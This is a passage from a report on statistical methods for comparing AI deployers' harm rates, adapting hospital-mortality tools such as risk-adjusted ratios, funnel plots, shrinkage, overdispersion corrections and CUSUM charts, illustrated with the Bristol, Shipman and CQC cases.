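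Suppose deployer C makes 10,000 decisions with an old version of a program and records 30 harms. Across all versions, the reference rate for its cases is 0.2 per cent, so the expected number of harms is 20 and the ratio of recorded to expected harms is 1.5. Among deployers using the same old version, the rate is 0.3 per cent, so the expected number is 30 and the ratio is 1.0. C therefore manages the old version as well as its peers do, and the ten harms above the first expected number are associated with the version.

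Which ratio to use depends on the purpose. A public comparison should not adjust for software version, because outdated software does not make the harm to a loan applicant or patient any smaller. Someone studying whether human review works should compare deployers on the same version, because otherwise a good model could make useless reviewers look effective. A regulator needs both ratios. If C could have upgraded cheaply, the ten harms count against C, but if no better version existed, they are a reason to question the vendor.

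Adjusting for the version has practical limits too. If only one deployer uses a version, that deployer is its own reference group, and its ratio will be 1 however many people it harms. The adjustment also requires a dated record of every update, which a deployer may not have if a vendor changes a hosted model mid-year and the deployer doesn't notice.

### When adjustment increases the bias

An imperfect adjustment can be worse than none, although analysts often assume otherwise. Mohammed and colleagues show why. Two hypothetical hospitals each admit 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of illness, and each has 1,500 deaths. Their patients and care are identical. One hospital records illnesses fully, so its expected deaths are also 1,500 and its ratio of actual to expected deaths, which English hospitals multiply by 100, is 100. The other often leaves illnesses off the record, which makes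 its patients look healthier than they are. Its expected deaths fall to 743 and its ratio rises to 202, so it seems twice as deadly, even though comparing the unadjusted deaths would have been fair.

This error is the *constant risk fallacy*, the assumption that a recorded characteristic carries the same risk everywhere. It can occur even when the records are accurate. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies and send them home the same day. The model overestimates the risk to those hospitals' patients.

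Mohammed and colleagues looked for the fallacy at four hospitals in the English West Midlands, whose published ratios ranged from 88 to 143. They tested whether each characteristic had the same relation to death at every hospital. The relation was the same for sex and deprivation, and very nearly the same for age. For the index of other illnesses, it differed between hospitals in the first two years, but the differences faded as the hospitals began to record more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that record-keeping had caused them. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from 10 to 20 per cent, and these patients died less than half as often as other emergency patients.

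A study of four hospitals cannot show how common the problem is. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving other illnesses out of the calculation moved the ratio by more than five points at only 16 per cent of English hospital trusts. But the effect can be large at hospitals that keep poor records. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, a graph from the unit that produced the ratios shows that hospitals with 2.5 diagnosis codes per patient scored 15 to 20 points worse than those with about six. A biased ratio can still correctly identify a bad hospital. One of the four in the study was Mid Staffordshire, where a public inquiry later found appalling neglect of patients.

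Deployers could exploit the same weakness deliberately. If deployer A relabels 1,000 of its low-risk decisions as high-risk, its expected harms rise from 19 to 28 and its ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.36. Relabelling about 2,100 would lower the ratio to 1, although A would still have harmed 38 people. US agencies have the opposite incentive, because dropping the federal high-impact label frees them from safeguards. A regulator might get more honest labels if it used the same one to calculate expected harms and to decide which safeguards apply, since a deployer that relabelled decisions to lower its ratio would also take on more duties.

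English hospitals' mortality ratios may have improved partly because of changes in recording. Robinson (2010), in *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality*, a report for a company that sold such analyses, notes that hospital deaths barely changed, from 225,439 in 2004–05 to 222,738 in 2008–09. The ratios fell because expected deaths rose. But hospitals may have been treating more or sicker patients, so the improvement may have been real.

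The simplest check is to look at the observed and expected figures in the ratio separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for a hospital trust in Shropshire whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths were stable, so expected deaths must have fallen. At deployer A, relabelling low-risk decisions as "high-risk" would suddenly raise expected harms. It would also lower the harm rate for "high-risk" decisions from 1.1 to about 0.7 per cent, assuming the relabelled decisions caused harm as often as A's other low-risk ones.

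An unusual harm rate in one class is only a reason to investigate. It could mean that the deployer labels cases differently, that its high-risk cases are milder, or that it handles them better. If it handles them better, the ratio is correct. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can separate such explanations and recommend "detective work". For a deployer, this could mean giving an outside reviewer a random sample of cases with the labels removed and asking which are high-risk.

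### Organizations that look harder find more

Diagnoses depend on how hard doctors look for illness, which is a problem even when nobody is careless or dishonest. Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, followed 51,914 older Americans on Medicare who moved between regions. They grouped the regions into fifths by how intensively doctors and hospitals treated patients near the end of life. Before moving, people who started in the same fifth mostly had similar health records, regardless of where they went.

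Their records then diverged. Among people who started in the least intensive fifth of regions, the number of major diagnoses rose by 101 per cent for those who moved to a more intensive region and by 62 per cent for those who stayed within the same fifth. After the moves, risk scores, which Medicare calculates largely from diagnoses, were on average 19 per cent higher in the most intensive regions than in the least intensive. The movers had probably not become that much sicker, since death rates in the following year were the same whether people had moved to a more or a less intensive region. Song and colleagues calculate that overstating risk by 19 per cent would make a region's adjusted death rate look 15 per cent lower.

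The movers may have differed in ways the records missed, and the main analysis left out anyone who died within three years. Still, the result suggests that comparisons of AI deployers could mislead. A lender that investigates its applicants thoroughly will find more reasons to class them as risky than one that barely looks, even if the applicants are the same. Its expected harms will then be higher, which will improve its ratio.

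The number of harms a deployer records also depends on how hard it looks for them. Hospitals almost always notice a death, but a bank may never learn that it wrongly refused a loan. A careless deployer could therefore record too few risks, which makes its ratio look worse, and too few harms, which makes it look better. Readers cannot tell from the ratio alone which error is larger.

### Following patients who move

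Studying people who move can also help separate the effects of patients from those of doctors. In 2010 Medicare spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. If Miami's doctors cause the whole difference, a patient who moves to Minneapolis should soon receive about as much care as people there. If instead Miami's patients are sicker or want more treatment, the mover's care should stay at the Miami level.

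Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, applied this idea to 2.5 million Medicare patients, about half a million of whom moved once between 1998 and 2008. Their equation is

*y*ᵢⱼₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ + *τ*ₜ + *x*ᵢₜ*β* + *e*ᵢⱼₜ.

Here *y* is the logarithm of the amount of care that patient *i* receives in region *j* in year *t*. *α* captures the patient's lasting characteristics, including unrecorded illnesses and preferences, and *γ* captures the region's. *τ* captures changes that affect everyone in a given year, *xβ* adjusts for age and the number of years before or after a move, and *e* is the remainder. For someone who never moves, *α* and *γ* are both fixed, so only their sum is observable. When a patient moves, *γ* changes while *α* stays the same.

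In the year patients moved, their use of care shifted by about half the difference between the two regions, then stayed at the new level. The shift was about the same size for moves to low-use and high-use regions. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that patients account for 47 per cent of the difference between regions with above-average and below-average use, and places for 53 per cent. The patients' share ranged from 9 to 71 per cent across different kinds of care. It was large for preventive care, where patients have more say, and smaller for scans and other tests.

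Even after correction for the bias that Song and colleagues found, recorded health could explain only about a quarter of the variation. The rest of the variation due to patients reflects their preferences or unrecorded illness. Ordinary risk adjustment would have left this part unexplained, and doctors might have been blamed for it.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Nothing else changes at the time of the move in a way linked to the destination. If people who suddenly fell ill tended to move to Miami for treatment, Miami's doctors would look more extravagant than they are. The model allows for movers being sicker than other people, and for moving itself being bad for health.
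- A region raises or lowers every patient's care by the same percentage. This would fail if a region gave everyone the same extra flu shot.
- Doctors treat newcomers as they treat long-term residents.
- Patients do not carry habits from their old region. Finkelstein and colleagues found little sign of this in the years around a move, but they could not rule out habits formed over decades.

Even if all four hold, some of the variation attributed to places may be warranted. Surgeons in some places may operate more because they are better at it, as in Chandra and Staiger's model. The design divides the variation by source but does not measure how much of it is warranted.

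### What could move between AI deployers

An AI tool installed at many sites, such as the sepsis model at nine hospitals, might serve as the counterpart of a patient who moves, because the tool stays the same while the deployer changes. An analyst could replace the patient term in the equation with a term for the tool and estimate the deployer's effect, but only if deployers' tools overlap. If one hospital uses only tool X, another uses only tool Y, and no other hospital uses both, the analyst can't separate the tools' effects from the hospitals' effects.

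A more serious difficulty is that patients keep their illnesses when they move, whereas a tool is used on a different population at each site. Any unrecorded difference between those populations becomes part of the estimated deployer effect. So although comparing sites that use the same tool removes differences between tools, the analyst still has to adjust for risk and faces the constant risk fallacy.

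A takeover comes closer to the original design because the management changes while the people served stay much the same. Suppose a hospital group with a ratio of 0.8 buys a hospital with a ratio of 1.6, and within a year the hospital's ratio falls to 1.2. Half the gap has closed, which suggests that the group's practices matter and that the rest of the gap is due to something the takeover did not change, such as the patients or the shortage of nurses.

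The assumptions are harder to defend for takeovers than for patients who move. New owners may replace the AI model, the staff and the oversight together. They may buy hospitals after an unusually bad year, when the ratio would have fallen anyway. They may also change how staff record incidents, so a hospital may seem more dangerous only because its staff record incidents more honestly. An analyst could reduce these problems by including takeovers by worse-performing groups and having the same outside reviewers judge cases from before and after the sale. There would still be far fewer takeovers than the half a million people who moved.

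Health researchers have also begun to use patients' moves to study particular ways of organizing care. *Spending Changes After Moving to Areas With Greater ACO Participation* follows Medicare patients who moved between areas with different shares of patients in accountable care organizations, groups of providers with a financial incentive to control spending. These patients never belonged to one themselves. An equivalent study of AI would compare takeovers by groups that require local testing with takeovers by groups that do not.

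Researchers can compare AI deployers by giving them identical cases. For example, two lenders could process copies of the same 500 loan applications, whereas hospitals in Miami and Minneapolis cannot treat the same patient at the same time. If both lenders use their normal software and reviewers, differences in the applicants cannot explain any difference in the decisions. The copies would have to be mixed in with ordinary applications so that reviewers did not take special care with them. The test would not measure what happens after a decision, such as whether a rejected applicant manages to appeal.

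## Separating real differences from chance

Two lenders that process the same 500 loan applications can make different numbers of mistakes through luck alone. Luck affects every comparison between deployers, including observed-to-expected ratios, and affects small deployers most. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, but some of their methods can make real danger look like ordinary variation.

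Suppose a regulator wants to know how well deployers' staff catch AI errors. Each deployer runs a seeded-error test, and the regulator records the share of planted errors that pass human review. The group average is 2 per cent. Doctors in experiments have missed far more, but a low rate makes the example resemble the hospital death rates for which statisticians developed these methods.

### Why small organizations fill both ends of a league table

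In a hypothetical group of 100 small deployers, each tests its reviewers with 50 planted errors, and the reviewers at every deployer miss 2 per cent of errors in the long run. The probability that a deployer's reviewers miss none of the 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, so about 36 deployers would report a perfect record. About eight would report three or more misses, a rate of at least 6 per cent. A large deployer with equally good reviewers and 5,000 planted errors would nearly always report a rate between 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. In a league table, small deployers would rank both best and worst, with the large one in the middle.

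The same thing happens in surgery. *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) ranked American hospitals by deaths among Medicare patients in 2003 and 2004. Hospitals that removed part or all of the pancreas did so for an average of only six of these patients over the two years. Death rates for this operation ranged from zero in the best fifth of hospitals to 57 per cent in the worst. Of the 428 hospitals in the best group, 403 had no deaths.

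A perfect record is a poor guide to future performance. MDedge reports on another study by Dimick, which found that hospitals with no deaths from pancreatic cancer surgery later had a death rate of 11.2 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent at other hospitals. The zero-death hospitals also had fewer patients.

In 2004, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer calculated how many operations a hospital must perform to reliably distinguish a doubled death rate from bad luck. They then checked how many American hospitals performed that many in three years.

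| Operation | Cases needed | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Children's heart surgery | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Removal of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | Under 1% |

Hip replacement needs the most cases because only 0.3 per cent of patients die, so even a hospital with twice the normal risk will usually have few deaths or none. A government agency had recommended death rates as a measure of quality for all seven operations, but most hospitals had enough patients only for bypass surgery.

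### Building a funnel plot

In 2005 the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed replacing league tables of hospitals with a chart called a funnel plot. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe how England's health regulator used it. For the review example, the steps are:

1. Choose a target rate, *t*. This can be the group average or, as *Benchmarking survival outcomes* (2021) notes, an external standard. Here it is the average, 2 per cent.
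2. Mark each deployer as a point, with the number of planted errors, *n*, on the horizontal axis and the share missed on the vertical axis. Draw a level line at *t*.
3. For each value of *n*, calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would open between a deployer's result and the target: *s*₀ = √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*).
4. Draw curves above and below the line at *t* ± *ks*₀. Analysts usually draw one pair with *k* = 2, which contains about 95 per cent of results from deployers that are exactly on target, and another with *k* = 3.

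The standard error depends on the target, not on the deployer's own result, so a regulator can draw the curves before any results arrive. The curves narrow from left to right, which is why the chart is called a funnel plot.

| Planted errors | Limits at two standard errors | Limits at three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 to 4.3% | 0 to 5.4% |
| 500 | 0.7 to 3.3% | 0.1 to 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 to 2.9% | 0.7 to 3.3% |
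| 4,000 | 1.6 to 2.4% | 1.3 to 2.7% |

Deployer A's reviewers missed 6 of 150 planted errors, or 4 per cent. For a sample of that size, the standard error is 1.14 percentage points, so A is 1.75 standard errors above average and inside both limits. Deployer B's reviewers missed 120 of 4,000, or 3 per cent. B's standard error is only 0.22 points, so B is about 4.5 standard errors above average and outside both limits. B is the outlier, although a league table would rank A as worse.

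The formula is only approximate for A because so few misses are expected. An exact calculation shows that reviewers who miss 2 per cent in the long run would miss six or more out of 150 about one time in twelve. For B, the equivalent probability is less than one in ten thousand.

This does not clear A. If its reviewers really miss 4 per cent of errors, a test with 150 planted errors would put A above the two-standard-error limit only about 40 per cent of the time. A would have to plant roughly 500 errors to raise that to about 80 per cent.

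Funnel plots also work for records of what organizations do. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines* uses them to compare clinics on measures such as the share of patients who did not start treatment within a month of diagnosis. A regulator could use them to compare deployers on the share of software updates they failed to test.

### False alarms

If 1,000 sound deployers all have a true rate of 2 per cent, about 50 will fall outside the 95 per cent limits by chance, half of them looking too bad and half too good. About 3 will fall outside limits set at three standard errors.

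A group of outliers can include both real differences and chance results. Spiegelhalter and colleagues examined the change over a year in rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 English hospital trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals). Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95 per cent limits, compared with about eight expected by chance. Perhaps half of the 16 therefore really differed from the rest, but there was no way to tell from the chart which ones. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also criticize HealthGrades, an American rating system that gave either one or five stars to any hospital outside 90 per cent limits. Between 10 and 15 per cent of hospitals received one star, and a similar share received five. Since 5 per cent would be expected in each group by chance, between a third and a half of these ratings were probably wrong.

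Checking more measures produces more false alarms. England's regulator monitored more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. Even if every hospital had been exactly average, limits set at three standard errors would have produced about 270 false alarms for high death rates each time the regulator checked all the indicators.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. Suppose reviewers miss 4 per cent of errors at 20 of 1,000 deployers and 2 per cent at the other 980, and every deployer plants 500 errors. The two-standard-error limit would flag about 16 of the 20 bad deployers and about 25 sound ones. The three-standard-error limit would flag about 11 of the 20 and only two or three sound ones. The narrower limit is better if an inspection is cheap and a missed danger is serious. It would be a poor basis for a fine or a public warning, because most of the deployers it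 flagged would have done nothing wrong.

England's regulator tested whether statistical screening sent its inspectors to the right trusts. It combined many indicators to choose the trusts most likely to be breaking standards they claimed to meet, and inspected some others at random. In 2006 inspectors rejected 26 per cent of the claims they checked at the high-risk trusts and 13 per cent at the randomly chosen ones. Screening doubled the rate at which inspectors found problems, but they still accepted about three-quarters of the suspect claims.

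### Shrinkage

A funnel plot can flag a deployer, but it does not estimate how good the deployer is. An extreme result usually contains some luck, so the next result tends to be closer to average. In 2004 the British government told hospitals to cut MRSA infections and set each trust's targets from its count in a single baseline year. Taunton and Somerset had 23 cases in its baseline year, down from 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target in three of the next four years, largely because the target was based on one lucky year.

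*Shrinkage* corrects for luck by pulling each result toward the group average, and pulls hardest where there is least data. One way to do it is to add some imaginary cases at the average rate before calculating a deployer's rate. If a deployer's reviewers missed *x* of *n* errors, and the imaginary cases number *m*, then

estimated rate = (*x* + *mt*) / (*n* + *m*).

Adding 500 imaginary cases with ten misses (2 per cent) to each organization's data gives an estimate of 16/650, or 2.5 per cent, for A and 130/4,500, or 2.9 per cent, for B. A's own data make up less than a quarter of its total, so its rate moves most of the way to the average. B's rate hardly moves, and B now looks worse than A.

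The number of imaginary cases should depend on how much deployers' true rates vary. Adding 500 is right if those rates have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. If they varied more, a high result would be more likely to reflect bad reviewing, so the analyst should add fewer cases.

Dimick and colleagues tested whether shrinkage makes rankings more useful to patients. They ranked hospitals on deaths in 2003 and 2004, with and without shrinkage, and checked death rates in the following two years. For removal of the pancreas, the later death rate was 7.6 per cent in the fifth of hospitals ranked best without shrinkage and 2.7 per cent in the fifth ranked best with it. The rate was lower with shrinkage because nearly all the hospitals with no deaths had moved to the middle of the ranking. For bypass surgery, where most hospitals had plenty of patients, shrinkage made little difference.

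But shrinkage did not help identify the worst hospitals, and a regulator would want to identify the most dangerous deployers. Only six of the 208 hospitals in the worst fifth for pancreatic surgery moved toward the middle. The death rate is far below 50 per cent, so small hospitals often have no deaths by chance but seldom have a very high death rate by chance. The same would apply to deployers wherever harm is uncommon.

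Shrinkage can also hide a real problem with small organizations. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined the model behind Hospital Compare, a Medicare website that publishes death rates after heart attacks. The model put nearly all small hospitals close to the national average, which George and colleagues conclude is a mistake. A single small hospital has too few patients to show that the model is wrong, but small hospitals as a group clearly had a higher death rate than average. They propose including each hospital's volume, staffing and facilities in the model, so that a small hospital's estimate moves toward the rate for similar hospitals.

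This may matter for AI, since independent American hospitals are much less likely than hospitals in groups to test their models. Suppose small deployers' reviewers miss 3 per cent of errors on average. Shrinking A's miss rate toward that average gives 21/650, or 3.2 per cent, which is worse than B's 2.9 per cent. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which group the analyst compares A with, and A's 150 cases are too few to show which deployer is better.

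### When results vary more than chance allows

Often far more organizations fall outside the limits than chance and a few bad performers could explain. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues give four causes. First, very large numbers can make trivial differences stand out. If a deployer planted 400,000 errors and its reviewers missed just 2.1 per cent, it would be as many standard errors above average as B. Second, the measure may depend more on a policy, such as whether two people review each output, than on chance. Third, the risk adjustment may be poor, for instance because some deployers plant harder errors than others. Fourth, some organizations may be much worse than others.

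The simplest correction is to widen the limits until they fit the data. Let *z* be the number of standard errors between a deployer's result and the target. The overdispersion factor is the average of the squares of these numbers across all *N* deployers:

*φ* = (*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*ₙ²) / *N*.

If chance alone explains the variation, *φ* will be about 1. If *φ* is larger, the analyst multiplies every standard error by √*φ*, so a factor of 4 doubles the width of the limits. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* reports a factor of 4.39 for heart patients at 41 hospitals. Several hospitals were outliers before the correction. Afterwards, only one still had a rate high enough to cross a warning limit, and it crossed only the lower of the two.

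When the limits double, B falls from about 4.5 standard errors above average to about 2.3. It is still outside the inner limit, but a regulator that investigates only organizations beyond three standard errors would no longer investigate it.

The other common correction assumes that deployers' true rates vary around the average with a standard deviation of *τ*, and draws the limits at *t* ± *k*√(*s*₀² + *τ*²). Chance variation shrinks as volume grows but *τ* does not, so the limits eventually run almost parallel, as REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer this version because it usually fits the data better.

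The choice of method can determine which organizations come under suspicion. In data on emergency patients from the third quarter of 2006, the neglectful Mid Staffordshire trust was inside the limits when Spiegelhalter and colleagues doubled them, but outside when they used the second method. The second method is more lenient for B. If *τ* is half a percentage point, B is only 1.8 standard errors above average, because its large volume no longer does much to reduce the standard error.

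### How common failures widen the limits

Both corrections estimate the normal amount of variation from the same organizations that they are meant to judge. Suppose a group has 20 deployers, and 17 of them vary exactly as much as chance predicts, so that their squared *z* values average 1. The other three are B and two more deployers just as bad, each about 4.5 standard errors above a fixed target of 2 per cent. The overdispersion factor is then

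(17 × 1 + 3 × 20.4) / 20 = 3.9.

The limits almost double, so all three bad deployers drop to about 2.3 standard errors and are no longer flagged. If B had been the only bad deployer, the factor would have been about 2 and B would still have been flagged, at 3.2 standard errors. Each additional bad deployer therefore makes the others harder to detect.

*Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) warns of this problem in hospital comparisons, where outlying hospitals can affect the estimate of how much hospitals vary. The usual defence is Winsorizing, which replaces the most extreme results, perhaps the top and bottom tenth, with the next most extreme before calculating the factor. This works when only a few organizations are bad, but not when bad practice is common. In the group of 20, Winsorizing would replace the two highest results with the third highest, which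 also comes from a bad deployer, so the replacement changes nothing.

The choice of limits greatly changed how many English hospital trusts stood out for high death rates. An article in Significance, a magazine of the Royal Statistical Society, compares two sets of limits for the rates published in 2012. Thirty-four trusts had more deaths than the narrow limits allowed, but only ten exceeded the wider limits that the health service used. According to the article, the wider limits implicitly accept substantial variation between trusts, and hospitals would probably not have taken a list of 34 suspects seriously. Some of the other 24 trusts may have had sicker patients than the records showed, but the wider limits excused all 24 without anyone finding out which ones did.

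Persistent differences can remain hidden in this way for years. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023. Of 877 yearly results for individual units, only four were above the widest limits. Among the units that had passed, equally ill patients typically had 1.2 times the odds of dying in the worse of two randomly chosen units. At the average death rate, that is the difference between a 12 per cent risk and one of about 14 per cent. Some units had high death rates year after year without ever crossing the widest limits. Chance would not have kept rates high in the same units for so long, but the cause may not be bad care, since the risk adjustment leaves out some serious illnesses.

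A better approach is to widen the limits only for variation that has an acceptable explanation. *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers* (2019) tests this idea in simulations that attribute part of the variation between providers to incomplete risk adjustment and the rest to quality of care. In the group of 20 deployers, if the regulator attributed all the extra variation to incomplete risk adjustment, it would not investigate B. If it attributed only a quarter, B would be about 3.4 standard errors above average, and the regulator would investigate. The regulator cannot tell from the results alone which share is correct.

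In a seeded-error test, the regulator can give every deployer the same planted errors, which isn't possible with hospital patients. No deployer then has harder cases than the rest, so poor risk adjustment cannot explain the extra variation. Some allowance for chance may still be necessary. For example, a single exhausted reviewer could account for 40 of B's misses, in which case the misses would not be independent and the ordinary standard error would be too small. The regulator can check this by looking at who reviewed what.

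### Measuring variation across the whole group

A regulator may also want to know which practices vary most, so that it can start with those. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest is a poor way to find out, because small organizations produce extreme rates by chance. In 1982 Klim McPherson and colleagues proposed the *systematic component of variation* (SCV), which subtracts the variation expected from chance. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease* gives it in this form, where *O* is an organization's observed number of events, *E* the expected number and *N* the number of organizations:

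SCV = (100/*N*) × the sum of [(*O* − *E*)²/*E*² − 1/*E*].

The first term is the squared proportional gap between the observed and expected numbers. For uncommon events, chance alone gives this term an average of 1/*E*, so what remains after subtracting 1/*E* should reflect real differences. By convention, an SCV below 5 is low, 5 to 10 is high, and 10 or more is very high. Its square root is easier to interpret, since an SCV of 25 means that true rates typically differ from the average by about 50 per cent.

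Small organizations can still distort this measure of variation. At the average rate, A's reviewers would have missed three errors. They missed six, so A contributes 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. B's reviewers missed 120 errors when 80 were expected, and B contributes only 0.24, although it is much more likely to have a real problem. In a large group, small deployers with average results contribute negative amounts that offset A's, but in a group of ten, one unlucky deployer could make a practice look highly variable.

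Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, calculated the systematic component of variation (SCV) for six hospital procedures in 147 areas of Spain. The SCV was 25 for knee replacement and 7 for hip fracture, a condition that leaves doctors little choice about admission. Leaving out the most extreme tenth of areas lowered these figures to 14 and 4. In simulations, a related statistic based on shrinkage was better at distinguishing different degrees of variation. Neither statistic can separate warranted from unwarranted variation.

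### Groups in which everyone is unsafe

All of these methods fail if the whole group performs badly. *A test for monitoring under- and overtreatment in Dutch hospitals* (2017), which uses funnel plots to compare numbers of patients, acknowledges that its method cannot detect overtreatment common to every hospital. If reviewers at every deployer missed about 40 per cent of errors, roughly the share doctors missed in the experiment with AI-drafted messages, a funnel plot centred on the average would show no dangerous outliers. If one deployer's reviewers missed only 10 per cent, that deployer would be the outlier.

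A regulator therefore also needs an absolute standard, which, unlike the average, every organization could fail. It can put this standard in the funnel plot in place of the average. England's standard for emergency departments was that 98 per cent of patients should spend less than four hours there. In 2008–09, 139 trusts met it, 39 missed it by up to a percentage point and 12 missed it by more.

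Whoever sets such a standard must first decide how much harm is tolerable and who has the burden of proof when there is little data. Suppose the regulator allows reviewers to miss at most 5 per cent of planted errors. B's true rate is probably between 2.5 and 3.6 per cent, so B comfortably meets the standard despite being an outlier in its group. A's true rate could be between 1.5 and 8.5 per cent. If the regulator has to prove that A is unsafe, A can carry on as it is, but if A has to prove that it is safe, it must plant more errors to get a more precise estimate.

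## What data would expose a dangerous deployer

A funnel plot or an absolute standard can expose a dangerous organization only if somebody collects the right figures and looks at them. People in English medicine learned this from a children's heart unit, a family doctor who murdered his patients, and a regulator whose risk scores proved almost useless.

### Bristol, Shipman and the hospital regulator

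Between April 1991 and March 1995, surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary performed open-heart operations on 143 babies under a year old, and 41 of them died. At eleven other English centres the death rate for such babies was about 11 per cent, which would have meant 16 deaths at Bristol. A funnel plot would have put Bristol more than six standard errors above the rest.

These figures come from a national database of hospital admissions that the Department of Health held at the time. The surgeons also kept their own logs, and an anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, collected figures and spent years trying to interest his colleagues in them. The public inquiry, which reported in 2001, described Bristol as "awash with data", but no organization thought it was responsible for comparing the units' death rates. The inquiry also blamed a "club culture" at the hospital, according to *Accounting for failure*,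 a study of risk-based regulation. *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery* says that hospitals in England and Wales must now report every child's heart operation and that outsiders check the data each year.

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered about 250 patients over more than two decades, according to the inquiry into his crimes. Every death produced a certificate, and a cremation also required a form signed by a second doctor. But nobody counted deaths by family doctor, so the pattern stayed hidden in thousands of separate documents. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, who worked at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated and found nothing. Shipman killed three more people before his last victim's daughter, a solicitor, realized that her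 mother's will was a forgery.

In *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues tested a monitoring system on the death records of about 1,000 family doctors in five parts of England. A related analysis, *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003), suggests that such a system could have flagged Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, by the mid-1980s, more than a decade before his arrest. But Spiegelhalter recounts in *The Art of Statistics* (2019) that a pilot system also flagged a doctor with an even higher death rate. That doctor worked in a seaside town full of retirement homes and helped his patients to die at home when they wanted to. Monitoring could have shown that Shipman needed investigating, but it would have taken an investigation to distinguish him from the innocent doctor.

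The third case had plenty of data and plenty of people looking at it. From 2013 the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health and care regulator, combined about 150 indicators into one risk score for each hospital trust. It planned to use the scores to choose which trusts to inspect, but first it inspected trusts regardless of their scores, which made it possible to check the predictions. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections.

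| CQC's risk score | Inspectors found good care | Inspectors found poor care | Share poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts with low risk scores were slightly more likely to provide poor care. The top risk band was a somewhat better guide to the very worst trusts, since inspectors rated 22 per cent of trusts in that band "Inadequate", compared with 9 per cent of the others. But seven of the 13 inadequate trusts were outside the top band.

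One likely reason is that the score gave every indicator the same weight. A hospital could earn as many points for a low rate of staff flu vaccination as for a high death rate. Most of the figures also covered whole trusts, which can hide one dangerous ward in a group of hospitals. More indicators might not have helped. The CQC's previous tool combined hundreds of weighted indicators, and *Wisdom of patients* reports heavy criticism of its complexity and of the quality and timeliness of its data.

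The test is imperfect because the CQC did not inspect trusts in random order and inspectors can also be wrong. Even so, an earlier regulator's screening had doubled the rate at which its inspectors found problems, so the CQC could have produced a better score. Griffiths and colleagues point out that targeting has little value when most organizations are performing poorly, and suggest inspecting every trust in turn or choosing at random. Targeting would also have little value for a regulator of AI deployers if few of them had good safeguards.

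### Charts that update after every case

A funnel plot covers a finished period, so a unit that becomes dangerous in January might not stand out until the annual figures arrive. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts update after every case. Engineers invented them in the 1950s to monitor factories, and the researchers at Imperial College London who had analysed Bristol's data for the inquiry later applied them to hospitals.

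Let *p* be the expected probability that a decision harms someone, and let *y* equal 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. To look for a doubled rate of harm, the analyst starts the total *S* at zero and updates it after each decision:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + 0.69*y* − *p*).

With an expected rate of 1 in 1,000, each decision subtracts 0.001 from the total and each harm adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. When harms occur at the expected rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total keeps returning to zero. The total cannot go below zero, so years of good results cannot offset a sudden deterioration. If harms become twice as common, the total tends to rise until it crosses an alarm level.

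With the alarm set at 4, a sound deployer would trigger a false alarm about once every 207,000 decisions on average. A deployer whose harm rate had doubled would trigger the alarm after about 8,400 decisions, by which point it would have harmed about 17 people. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms. The expected harm rate comes from risk adjustment, so a deployer can delay the alarm by exaggerating how risky its cases are.

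Since 2007, the Imperial College system has checked mortality for 122 diagnoses and procedures every month at England's general hospital trusts. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, written by members of the team that runs the system, credits its alerts with a critical part in starting the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where the Mid Staffordshire trust neglected patients.

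*National hospital mortality surveillance system* uses the regulator's correspondence with trusts to examine what they did after receiving alerts. The trusts could usually identify something to improve. In Northern Devon, reviewers examined every death behind a 2015 alert and judged none of them preventable, but they found care that could have been better and errors in the diagnosis codes. The alerts therefore worked reasonably well as prompts for investigation, though an alert alone is not proof of bad care.

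### Why rare harms are hard to count

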